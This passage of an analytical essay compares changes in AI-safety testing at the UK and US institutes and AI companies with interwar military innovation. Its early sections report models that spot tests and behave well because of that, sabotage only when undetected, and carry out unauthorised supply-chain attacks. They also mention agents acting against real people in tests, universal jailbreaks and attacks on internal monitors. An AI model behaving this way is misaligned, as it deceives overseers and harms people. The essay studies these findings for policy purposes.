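Good results are harder to interpret here than in a capability test. Models could still reliably tell the tests from ordinary use when prompted, and a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason. AISI also acknowledged that a model might commit sabotage only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Better elicitation can raise a capability score that is too low, but it is less clear what would reveal a tendency that a model shows only outside tests.

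AISI updated the method in April 2026 because AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including safety research, and a model that did this work badly on purpose could make its successors less safe (AISI, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). By September AISI was also simulating supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

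AISI has also widened its tests to include the defences around models. In July 2026 it described attacks by its staff on the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. Its tests of safeguards against misuse have changed too. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a universal jailbreak, which is a method of getting round safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. The effort needed to break a system is therefore a more useful measure than whether it can be broken. For two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to obtain help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

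AISI also changed its own security rules. After AI agents in a July 2026 test acted against real people online, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the tests' design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The most recent change is in AISI's role. In 2024 it presented its lessons as the start of a conversation and declined to make firm recommendations. In July 2026 the ten-member international network of such institutes completed its first guidance on best practice (AISI, 2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) went further in October. It argues that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI wants to help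 write best practice that could later become formal standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements. It links the work to a commitment the Prime Minister made three weeks earlier.

### CAISI: new subjects, then silence

The American institute began with much the same subjects as the British one. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results in November and December 2024.

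When CAISI was renamed in June 2025, the Commerce Secretary broadened its remit to include foreign AI systems as well as American ones, and told it to assess the risk of hidden back doors and foreign influence. At the end of September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI tested the models' technical ability and security, and also measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which the joint tests of 2024 had not covered. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability.

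Testing Chinese models serves two easily confused purposes. Ranking models by country shows who is ahead, but not whether any of them is dangerous. The same results can serve as a warning, because many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. In 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A dangerous ability in the best closed model may therefore be freely available within about half a year.

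After that, there is very little public information about CAISI's methods. In April 2026 the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, Reuters reported, citing The Information. That same month, a new CAISI director left within days of his appointment, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News. It is unclear how much CAISI has changed its tests since then.

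### Company frameworks

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that Britain encouraged AI companies to publish their safety policies before the 2023 summit. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to do so, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. When METR first compared such policies in August 2024, all of them used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The companies have since revised their policies in different directions.

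Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards were not good enough for a model's abilities. Version 2, published in October 2024, lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval encouraged rushed elicitation. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades these policies, lowered Anthropic's score because the new version replaced some measurable commitments with general descriptions.

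In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access who try to steal a model. About a week later it released the first model to which it applied the standard, and critics objected to the timing of the change.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advanced. The new version promised regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, dancould grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. His objection is serious because a threshold fixed in advance is useful mainly when a company would prefer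 not to stop.

The risk reports combine more kinds of evidence. In a pilot, Anthropic (2025) used capability tests, alignment audits and monitoring data to assess Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the argument also applied to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. But such reports depend on the quality of their audits, and Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not warned of the severe misalignment behind its 2026 security incidents.

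OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* began as a trial version in December 2023, with four categories of risk and four levels in each. The April 2025 revision kept only the two highest levels, "high" and "critical". It removed persuasion from the categories, which OpenAI said it could handle through its usage rules, and added research on newer dangers, such as models that deliberately do badly in tests. It also relied more on automated tests, so that testing could keep up with more frequent releases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had quietly dropped a commitment to test versions of its models that had been trained further. A new clause allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

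Google DeepMind mostly added to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The February 2025 version recommended levels of security against theft and addressed the risk of a model deliberately deceiving its developers. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some unreleased models used widely inside the company. Critics have complained more about how the company applied its commitments than about the commitments themselves. In 2025 a group of British politicians accused it of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests.

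OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added a closely related danger. The two companies had models of roughly similar ability, so the technology alone can't explain the difference. Under Kier's theory, the difference would come from different beliefs inside the companies, but supporting that explanation would require evidence of those beliefs from before April 2025.

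### How long the changes took

Some of the delays can be dated from the public record. The starting dates below are judgements, because a problem may have existed for some time before anyone reported it.

| Change | Problem visible | New practice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI sorts its tests into tiers | Early 2024, as testing before release began | October 2024 | About 8 months |
| AISI tests models for research sabotage | November 2023, demonstration of a deceptive agent | November 2025 | 2 years |
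| AISI raises its token budgets | March 2026 | April 2026 in single tests, mid-2026 as a general method | 1 to 4 months |
| AISI restricts and monitors agents' internet access | July 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months |
| CAISI publishes tests of Chinese models | January 2025, release of DeepSeek's R1 | September 2025 | 8 months |

AISI changed fastest where it already had the means to act. Its staff could raise a token budget themselves and restrict internet access on their own systems, but testing for sabotage required a new kind of test. The two-year delay is also easier to excuse because the agents of 2023 were too weak to do much research, let alone sabotage it convincingly. However quick its methods are, AISI also needs access to models. It still has no legal power to demand that access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that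 its access to models before release has been under threat.

By analogy, Posen's explanation best fits the changes of remit, since ministers removed bias from AISI's agenda and the Commerce Secretary added foreign models to CAISI's. It fits the larger token budgets worst, because AISI gives only technical reasons for them and no minister is known to have asked for the increase. A defender of Posen could reply that spending more tokens on the same tasks is only a reform in Rosen's sense.

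The alignment tests are a stronger candidate for an innovation, but their origin is less clear. AISI's staff developed the methods, but the government's discussion paper for the 2023 summit had already named autonomous systems as one of three main areas of risk. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing who first asked for sabotage tests, and when.

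## Mavericks and the outsiders who back them

In Posen's theory, military innovation depends on a maverick officer and a politician finding each other, often through a book or a journalist. The officer can't get his idea adopted through normal channels because his colleagues would lose status or money. The politician needs expert help to answer the generals' objections. The officer supplies plans and arguments, and the politician uses budgets, orders and appointments to make the service change.

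A politician's backing for a maverick officer can fail. The politician may be out of office when the officer needs him, or the service may comply only on paper, as the US Army did when Kennedy pressed it on counterinsurgency. A minister who doesn't know enough to write a doctrine also probably can't tell a good maverick from a bad one.

### Fuller, Liddell Hart and Hobart

J. F. C. Fuller was the chief staff officer of the British Tank Corps in the First World War. His "Plan 1919" would have sent fast tanks through the front to attack German headquarters, so that the front-line troops would collapse for lack of orders. The war ended before anyone could try it. Fuller spent the 1920s arguing for a mechanised army, and his main backer was General George Milne, who became the army's professional head in 1926 and made Fuller his assistant.

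In 1927 the army offered Fuller command of an experimental mechanised force. He refused, mainly because the post also meant running an infantry brigade and a garrison. Brunetti-Lihach (2018), in *Voices from the Disruptors*, blames hubris, and adds that Fuller and his ally Basil Liddell Hart attacked senior generals so bitterly that they hurt the case for their own ideas. Fuller retired in 1933 and soon joined the British Union of Fascists, which made him useless to any mainstream politician.

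Liddell Hart, a retired captain who wrote about the army for the *Daily Telegraph* and then *The Times*, came much closer to Posen's model. Leslie Hore-Belisha became war minister in May 1937 with little knowledge of the army, and took Liddell Hart as his unofficial adviser. That December Hore-Belisha replaced the army's professional head and other senior generals. But Liddell Hart's strategic advice worked against his advice on tanks. He was also arguing that Britain should send few troops, if any, to fight on the Continent. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, held similar views, and the government gave the army little money for the kind of war in which armoured divisions would matter most.

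Percy Hobart, still a serving officer, commanded the army's tank brigade from 1934 and trained it to manoeuvre by radio. He believed that tanks could strike deep behind an enemy's front with little help from infantry. With Liddell Hart's support he became director of military training in 1937. The army sent him to Egypt the next year to form an armoured division, but his superiors there removed him in late 1939. By the summer of 1940 he was a lance-corporal in the Home Guard, the part-time local defence force. Liddell Hart publicised his case, and Winston Churchill, now prime minister, pressed reluctant generals to take him back. Hobart later trained the division that used specialised tanks, such as mine-clearers, on D-Day.

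Churchill's intervention is a clear example of a politician overruling a service on a maverick's behalf. But it came in wartime, and it did more to rescue the maverick's career than to change doctrine. The army did form tank units between the wars, but Milne and other officers were at least as responsible for that as any minister.

### De Gaulle and Reynaud

Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant-colonel, published *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards a Professional Army") in 1934. He wanted a force of about 100,000 long-service soldiers in armoured divisions that could attack while France was still calling up its conscripts. Paul Reynaud, a conservative member of parliament and former finance minister, took up the plan and put it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 1935.

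The Chamber rejected de Gaulle's proposal. He wanted professional soldiers to man the tanks, and many on the left feared that a professional army would threaten the Republic. The generals disliked the idea of dividing the army in two. The war minister, General Maurin, asked why France would want to attack when it had just spent billions on fortifications. A proposal for armoured divisions manned partly by conscripts might have met less resistance, so the failure partly reflects de Gaulle's choice to combine armoured divisions with a professional army. The rejection also fits Kier's argument that politicians judge an army by its place in domestic politics.

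Reynaud became prime minister in March 1940 and brought de Gaulle into the government in June, less than two weeks before it fell. Posen's pair now had power, but far too late to retrain the army. The army had already formed its first light mechanised division in 1935, at the urging of its own senior officers and a few months before Germany formed its first panzer divisions. De Gaulle's campaign seems to have had little influence on French doctrine, and may have made armoured divisions harder to discuss by associating them with a professional army.

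### Billy Mitchell

Mitchell, a general in the US Army's air arm, wanted an independent air force and argued that bombers had made battleships obsolete. In July 1921 his airmen sank the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland*. The public saw a battleship sink, but the Navy had some reason to say the test proved less than Mitchell claimed. The ship was anchored and had no crew to shoot back or repair damage, and Mitchell broke the Navy's rules for the test by not letting inspectors examine the ship between attacks.

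Mitchell's backers were newspapers and some members of Congress, none of whom could give the Army an order. In 1925, after a naval airship crashed, he publicly accused the War and Navy Departments of criminal negligence. A court martial suspended him for five years, and he resigned. President Coolidge had already appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which rejected an independent air force. In 1926, Congress passed a milder law that gave the air arm a new name, an assistant secretary and a plan for expansion.

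The Navy's reaction complicates Rosen's view that Mitchell did more harm than good. Admirals who feared losing their aircraft to the separate air force Mitchell wanted to create had good reason to support naval aviation, and this helped William Moffett, who headed the Navy's new aviation bureau. Mitchell may therefore have done more for carriers, which he disparaged, than for a separate air force.

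Brunetti-Lihach describes a contrasting case in the US Marine Corps. In the early 1920s, Earl Ellis wrote a plan for how Marines could seize defended islands in a war with Japan. Ellis drank heavily and was difficult to manage, but the Commandant, John Lejeune, protected him and gave him time to work. In 1934, after Ellis had died, the Marines published a landing manual based on his ideas. Ellis didn't need a politician's backing because the head of his own service supported him, which is much closer to Rosen's account than to Posen's.

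### The 1937 fighter decision

Posen's best evidence is therefore British air defence. Thomas Inskip, a lawyer and politician appointed to coordinate defence, reviewed spending in late 1937. The RAF wanted a large bomber force to retaliate in kind if Germany attacked. Inskip thought Britain first had to "repulse a knock-out blow within the first few weeks", and could then win a long war through sea power. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, he decided to buy more fighters than the RAF had asked for. The Air Staff objected, but the Cabinet sided with Inskip in December.

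The case for crediting the RAF is that Inskip could buy more fighters only because airmen, engineers and officials had already produced good ones. The Hurricane had flown in 1935 and the Spitfire in March 1936, and the Air Ministry had ordered both before Inskip's review. Fighter Command had existed since July 1936. Its head, Hugh Dowding, had overseen research for the Air Ministry and was building up the warning network. The Strategy Bridge calls him a "system-builder".

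The RAF's expansion plans help to show how much ministers added. The 1936 plan provided for 420 front-line fighters. The Air Staff itself proposed 532 in autumn 1937, the Cabinet approved 608 in April 1938, and the plan after the Munich crisis that autumn had 800. So the RAF was already moving towards more fighters, and the largest increase came after a crisis that alarmed nearly everyone. The planned number of bombers fell by less than a tenth between the 1937 proposal and the April 1938 plan, so Inskip's decision was more a change of priority than a conversion to defence.

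Inskip's motives also fit Posen's theory poorly. Fighters were cheaper than bombers and quicker to build, and Inskip worked with a panel of senior civil servants, one of them from the Treasury. These officials gave him much of the advice that the theory expects from a maverick. Dowding was an air marshal near the top of his service, and there is little sign that he plotted with ministers against it. The decision is good evidence that civilians can impose a priority that a service dislikes, but weaker evidence that they need a maverick to do so.

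### How Liddell Hart improved his own record

Mavericks have a large place in the history of the period despite these results, partly because they wrote so much of it. Fuller, Liddell Hart, de Gaulle and Mitchell were all prolific authors, while the officers who sat on equipment committees left mostly minutes. Readers also remember the officers who were right about tanks and have forgotten most of those who were just as stubborn about something that failed.

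Liddell Hart also shaped the evidence in his own favour. After 1945 he interviewed captured German generals, who had good reason to please a sympathetic and well-known British writer. When Heinz Guderian, the best-known German tank commander, published his memoirs, Liddell Hart asked him to add a passage crediting Liddell Hart with the idea of long-range armoured attacks. Guderian agreed, and the passage appeared in the English edition of 1952 but not in the German original.

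In *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Liddell Hart had exaggerated his influence on the Germans and played down his opposition to a continental army, a position that looked much worse after the fall of France. The historian Azar Gat later replied that German officers had read British writing on tanks closely in the 1930s, including Liddell Hart's. Both can be right, since readers may learn from an author without taking their doctrine from him. The Strategy Bridge still describes Guderian as seeking out the latest British theorists, citing Posen's 1984 book, which predates Mearsheimer's.

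A maverick's own account shows what he wanted and whom he blamed, but the organisation's dated records are better evidence of what he changed.

### The British taskforce of 2023

The same caution applies to the founding of AISI, because its chair wrote much of the early public record. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. A month later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by asking about the risks and got each of them to promise access to new models before release.

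In June Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay warning against a race to build "God-like" AI. His position was unusual. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and had delegated authority modelled on that of the group that bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

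Hogarth found one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later, his team had more than 50 years of combined experience in advanced AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), and by the end of October it had 150 years (Hogarth, 2023, *Second progress report*). Combined experience is an odd measure, because one senior professor can add decades to it. AISI's *Fourth progress report* gives a more useful figure of over 30 technical researchers by May 2024. One recruit, Jade Leung, took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*.

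Sunak's role was similar to that of Posen's politician. Rajkumar was the closest to a maverick, and the taskforce credited him with influencing many of the government's early decisions. The analogy is weak at the last step, because there was no established testing body to reform and nobody in the department had built a career on an older way of testing models. Hogarth hinted at a struggle with bureaucracy, but it seems to have been about getting things done quickly in government rather than overturning a doctrine.

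Experts were hard to judge because some had ties to AI companies. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, whose models the government hoped to test. Byline Times (2023) questioned the independence of the taskforce's advisers, including Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. The department did not respond when asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company. Hogarth had agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built such models. Declarations and sales of shares can only reduce the problem, because in a new field almost everyone who knows enough to advise a minister has worked with the companies or hopes to.

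Sunak's authority also did not extend to the AI companies. His officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials later admitted privately that asking had been a mistake. Under the compromise TIME describes, AISI would test models on the companies' computers, and the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would not type in classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead, on the assumption that a model able to plan advanced experiments with it could do the same with a dangerous one. An interwar minister could at least order his own generals to cooperate, but Sunak had to negotiate with the companies, and the terms they agreed on shaped how AISI tests.

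The new institute survived an early test when Sunak, its sponsor, lost office in July 2024. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. By then it had served under a third prime minister, Andy Burnham. AISI now gives its budget as £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. Some of the outsiders have also become insiders. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while working at AISI, and Henry de Zoete, who had held that post earlier, became AISI's director. Rosen would expect this of a lasting change, although ministers have altered the institute's remit since Sunak left.

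### Independent testers and company dissenters

METR and Apollo Research had expertise but no authority. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* describes METR as a specialist in models' ability to copy themselves without help, and Apollo as one in deception and scheming. METR began as ARC Evals, part of a research centre that Christiano co-founded, and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the taskforce existed. The taskforce made it a partner in September 2023 and had 11 partner organisations by the end of October. The partnerships suited both sides, since the government had a prime minister's promise of access but few people who knew how to use it.

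This is probably the closest match in AI testing to Posen's pairing of authority with expertise. The main difference is that these testers work outside the companies they study, so a company can't demote them for saying something unwelcome, but it can stop inviting them. They also can't see most of what happens inside a company between tests.

Some AI company employees have raised safety concerns publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. In June, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter asking for protection for staff who warn the public about risks.

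The dissent had some results. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements not to criticise it, and a California law of 2025 protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks and requires those developers to publish their safety frameworks. The dissenters' influence on that law is hard to judge because other campaigners wanted similar things. It is even harder to find a test that a company added or changed because an employee had protested in public. The best-known dissenters had left, so they no longer had a say in test plans, as was the case for Mitchell after 1926. Staff who won such arguments in private would leave much less public evidence, so the public cases may make dissent look less effective than it is.

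### How task length became an official measure

The "time horizon" measure of AI ability began at METR, an independent tester, and later entered government practice. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR wanted a measure that would mean something outside a benchmark. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure for leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

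The calculation uses a standard curve for test scores, which *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) sets out:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. METR measured difficulty by the time humans take, on a logarithmic scale. When θ equals β, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, which gives the 50 per cent horizon. For an 80 per cent chance, a(θ − β) must equal ln 4, about 1.39. If a is 0.6 and each unit of difficulty is a doubling of human time, the task must be about 2.3 doublings shorter, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a horizon of about 24 minutes at 80 per cent.

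People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI works, and that the human times are closer to those of a new employee than of somebody who knows the project. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

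The method went from outside research to official use in about nine months. By July 2025 an independent researcher had applied it to cyberattacks, using four existing sets of tasks and a new one. AISI published its own version for cyber tasks that December, and credited METR with the method. The length of the tasks that models could complete half the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The time this length took to double was one of the headline findings in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

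AISI then adapted the measure. In May 2026 it used an 80 per cent success rate, and by then it had timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks. The December figures had relied on experts' estimates. AISI also compared its doubling time of 4.7 months with the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results. The agreement is encouraging because the two bodies used different tasks, but any fault in their shared method would affect both figures.

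ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but with a kink in the relationship for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. An institute can therefore trust the trend more than any fixed threshold for danger, such as a horizon of eight hours.

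Like AISI's cyber tests, METR's measure has run short of long tasks. By May 2026 METR considered its figures unreliable above 16 hours. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Human working time is a poor guide to the difficulty of such tasks if they have no clear end point.

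No minister is known to have ordered AISI to use task length. AISI and METR had worked together since 2023, they read each other's research, and AISI's staff could try the method without anyone's permission. PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure* notes that METR also adopted a tool from AISI, moving its tests to Inspect, the testing software that AISI had released for free. This looks more like the copying between professionals that Farrell and Terriff describe than like Posen's alliance of maverick and politician.

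Adopting the measure also threatened nobody's status, which may be why it met so little visible resistance. AISI uses the trend to help the government prepare for more capable models, but has not tied any horizon to release decisions. A proposal to do so would give companies a much stronger reason to object.

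## Careers and control of resources

AISI could adopt METR's measure of task length without anyone losing a job. Aircraft carriers were harder to adopt, because a navy that took them seriously would eventually have to give some of its best commands to aviators. Rosen uses carriers to show that a new idea survives this conflict only if its supporters have a route to senior rank, and their own money and staff in the meantime. The British, American and Japanese navies all built carriers between the wars, but they offered their aviators very different career prospects.

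### Moffett and the US Navy

William Moffett had commanded a battleship before he took charge of American naval aviation in March 1921. Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics that July, and he became its first chief. The bureau designed, bought and repaired the Navy's aircraft. It could also recommend which officers should train as flyers and where they should serve, although another bureau made the appointments.

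Control of money mattered as much as control of people. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, points out that the bureau could pay for engine starters, better engines and arresting gear (the wires that stop a landing aircraft) without defending each item in every year's budget. Many obstacles to flying from a ship were small technical problems like the ones this equipment addressed.

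By law, the chief and at least 70 per cent of the bureau's officers had to be pilots or observers. Moffett, who was 52, took a course and in June 1922 became the Navy's first qualified aviation observer. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for pilots and observers, and command of air stations, flying schools and flying units for pilots. This gave young pilots a path to commanding some of the Navy's largest ships. John Towers, one of the Navy's earliest pilots, was second-in-command and then captain of the *Langley*, the first American carrier. According to Defense Media Network, he became head of the bureau's plans division in 1928 and assistant chief a year later. He became chief in 1939.

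The 1926 law also drew ambitious officers from the rest of the fleet into aviation. Ernest King learned to fly at 48 and William Halsey at 52, and both went on to command carriers. Some early pilots resented these latecomers. But the latecomers already had seniority that most young pilots would not reach for another fifteen years, so aviation gained senior officers much sooner than if it had waited for its young pilots to be promoted.

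Moffett stayed in the job until he died in an airship crash in 1933. Van Tol thinks Moffett's twelve years there gave him credibility with Congress and with the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised on what ships to build. They also let him protect people who were experimenting and influence junior officers' promotions. Van Tol admits that such long tenure is risky, because a bad chief with the same protection could have done damage for twelve years.

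The career path did not produce a carrier doctrine by itself. The Navy had seven carriers before Pearl Harbor, but Jones (2026) finds in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that its official thinking still centred on a battle between battleships. King himself warned in 1939 against using carriers for sustained strikes. The path was also slow. Marc Mitscher, an early flyer who qualified as a pilot in 1916, did not lead the fast carrier force until 1944, even with a war to speed up promotion.

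Jones credits the wartime rewriting of doctrine mainly to Admirals Nimitz, Sherman, Halsey, Fletcher and Mitscher. All but Nimitz and Fletcher were aviators. The career path seems to have given the Navy many people who could write a carrier doctrine once the war made one urgent, and it probably also helped that they had colleagues elsewhere in the fleet who would listen to them.

### What the Royal Navy gave up in 1918

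Britain led the world in carriers at the end of the First World War. But on 1 April 1918 the government had already merged the Royal Navy's air service into the new RAF, transferring some 55,000 people and 3,000 aircraft. Van Tol argues that these people included the men who might have become British counterparts to Moffett. In the RAF, their promotion depended on belief in strategic bombing.

From 1924 British naval officers could fly with what became the Fleet Air Arm, while holding ranks in both the Navy and the RAF. Flying was a poor route to becoming an admiral because it took officers away from the shipboard work that led to promotion. The Air Ministry also controlled the supply of aircraft, and the RAF consistently opposed plans for carriers to hold more of them. An American admiral refused by one office could try Congress or the newspapers, while a British admiral had to take his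 case to the Air Ministry, which was often hostile.

Hush-Kit's *Fleet Air Arm myths, No. 4* (2020) disputes the story that admirals cared only for battleships, pointing out that the Royal Navy had six carriers in service in 1939. The correction is fair, but ships were the part of naval aviation that the Admiralty still controlled. The aircraft, which it did not control, looked much worse. *The Fleet Air Arm of the Royal Navy*, a table of wartime strength, lists 232 front-line aircraft in September 1939, of which only 36 were fighters.

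Thomas Inskip, the minister who put fighters ahead of bombers in 1937, also recommended that year that the Admiralty regain control of its aviation. It took full control on 24 May 1939, just over three months before the war. According to FAAOA's *On this day 24 May 1939* (2013), the RAF immediately asked for the return of all its aircrew. The Royal Navy's front line grew to 387 aircraft by September 1941, but it could not quickly produce captains and admirals with twenty years' experience in naval aviation. According to the U.S. Navy's account of the period, the 1918 merger had serious consequences for the British in the Second World War.

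Inskip's decision is useful evidence on the dispute between Posen and Rosen. As Posen would expect, a minister moved aircraft, budgets and authority from one service to another within two years, against the wishes of the service that lost them. But there was still a shortage of senior naval airmen, which Rosen would expect.

### Japan's missing officers

Japan fits Rosen's account less neatly, though Tsukamoto's doctoral thesis, *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* (2016), concludes that the account explains innovation in the Japanese navy better than the other main theories do. Rosen sat on the thesis committee, which is a reason to give the evidence in the thesis more weight than its conclusion.

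Some of the Japanese evidence looks similar to the American evidence. In 1927 the Japanese navy created a Naval Aviation Department, which controlled nearly everything about naval flying except operations, including administration, technology and training. The navy also kept control of its aircraft, though the army repeatedly proposed a unified air force between 1920 and 1936. Naval officers cited Britain's experience as a reason to refuse.

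When the Pacific War began, about 90 per cent of Japanese naval aviators were noncommissioned, whereas more than 70 per cent of American naval pilots were officers. The Japanese navy was committed to promoting graduates of its Naval Academy as far as captain. If it had trained enough officers to fly all its aircraft, it would have had far more graduates than senior posts, and its leaders feared upsetting the hierarchy. They trained petty officers instead, and later recruited teenagers directly from civilian life. They hoped to keep at least 15 per cent of aviators as officers, but the share sometimes fell to 10 per cent. A former head of naval personnel later put it at 6 to 8 per cent.

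Aviation therefore had too few officers to fill its own commands. Surface officers, who needed no flying qualification, captained most of the carriers with aviators on their staffs. The aviation department also had no long-serving head like Moffett. Isoroku Yamamoto, the best-known supporter of naval aviation, led it for only 19 months.

Junior aviators still had considerable influence because their commanders depended on them. Minoru Genda, a staff officer and pilot, did much of the planning for Pearl Harbor with little interference from his admiral, Chuichi Nagumo. This helps reconcile the attack with Daniels's claim that Japan failed to develop officers with aviation experience. A few able pilots could plan a massed strike and persuade admirals to approve it, but they lacked the rank to change the navy's purpose. Its planners continued to base their ideas on battleships until the navy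 had lost four carriers at Midway.

The shortage also mattered once the losses began. Japan had about 600 carrier pilots at the time of Pearl Harbor, and their average of 800 flying hours made them the best trained in the world by that measure. But it had fewer than 3,500 operational naval pilots in all, compared with 8,000 on active duty in the US Navy and Marine Corps, and it could not spare enough experienced ones to teach. Tsukamoto blames the recruitment policy for much of this, but he also blames Japan's limited capacity to build aircraft and its plan for one decisive battle instead of a long war. Those two problems would have remained even if every pilot had been an officer.

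### The three navies in numbers

| | Britain | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 6 in service, 1939 | 6 in the attack on Pearl Harbor, plus smaller ones | 7 before Pearl Harbor |
| Naval aircraft, May 1938 | 214 | 271 | 705, including 198 flying boats |
| Who controlled naval aircraft | Air Ministry until 1939 | Naval Aviation Department from 1927 | Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 |
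| Who captained carriers | Mostly surface officers | Mostly surface officers | Pilots and observers, by law |

The aircraft figures come from an answer to Parliament by the minister for the navy, Duff Cooper (Hansard, 1938), and need some care. A year earlier, Cooper had put Japan's total at 461 aircraft (Hansard, 1937), 190 more than in 1938. Japan is very unlikely to have lost that many while it was expanding its forces for a war in China. The later figure leaves out land-based aircraft, which probably explains most of the drop. Cooper also warned in 1937 that the British and foreign figures were not comparable. Even so, the US Navy had 507 aircraft excluding flying boats, well over twice as many as Britain. Britain was much closer to the others in ships than in aircraft.

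### Whether the Pacific explains it

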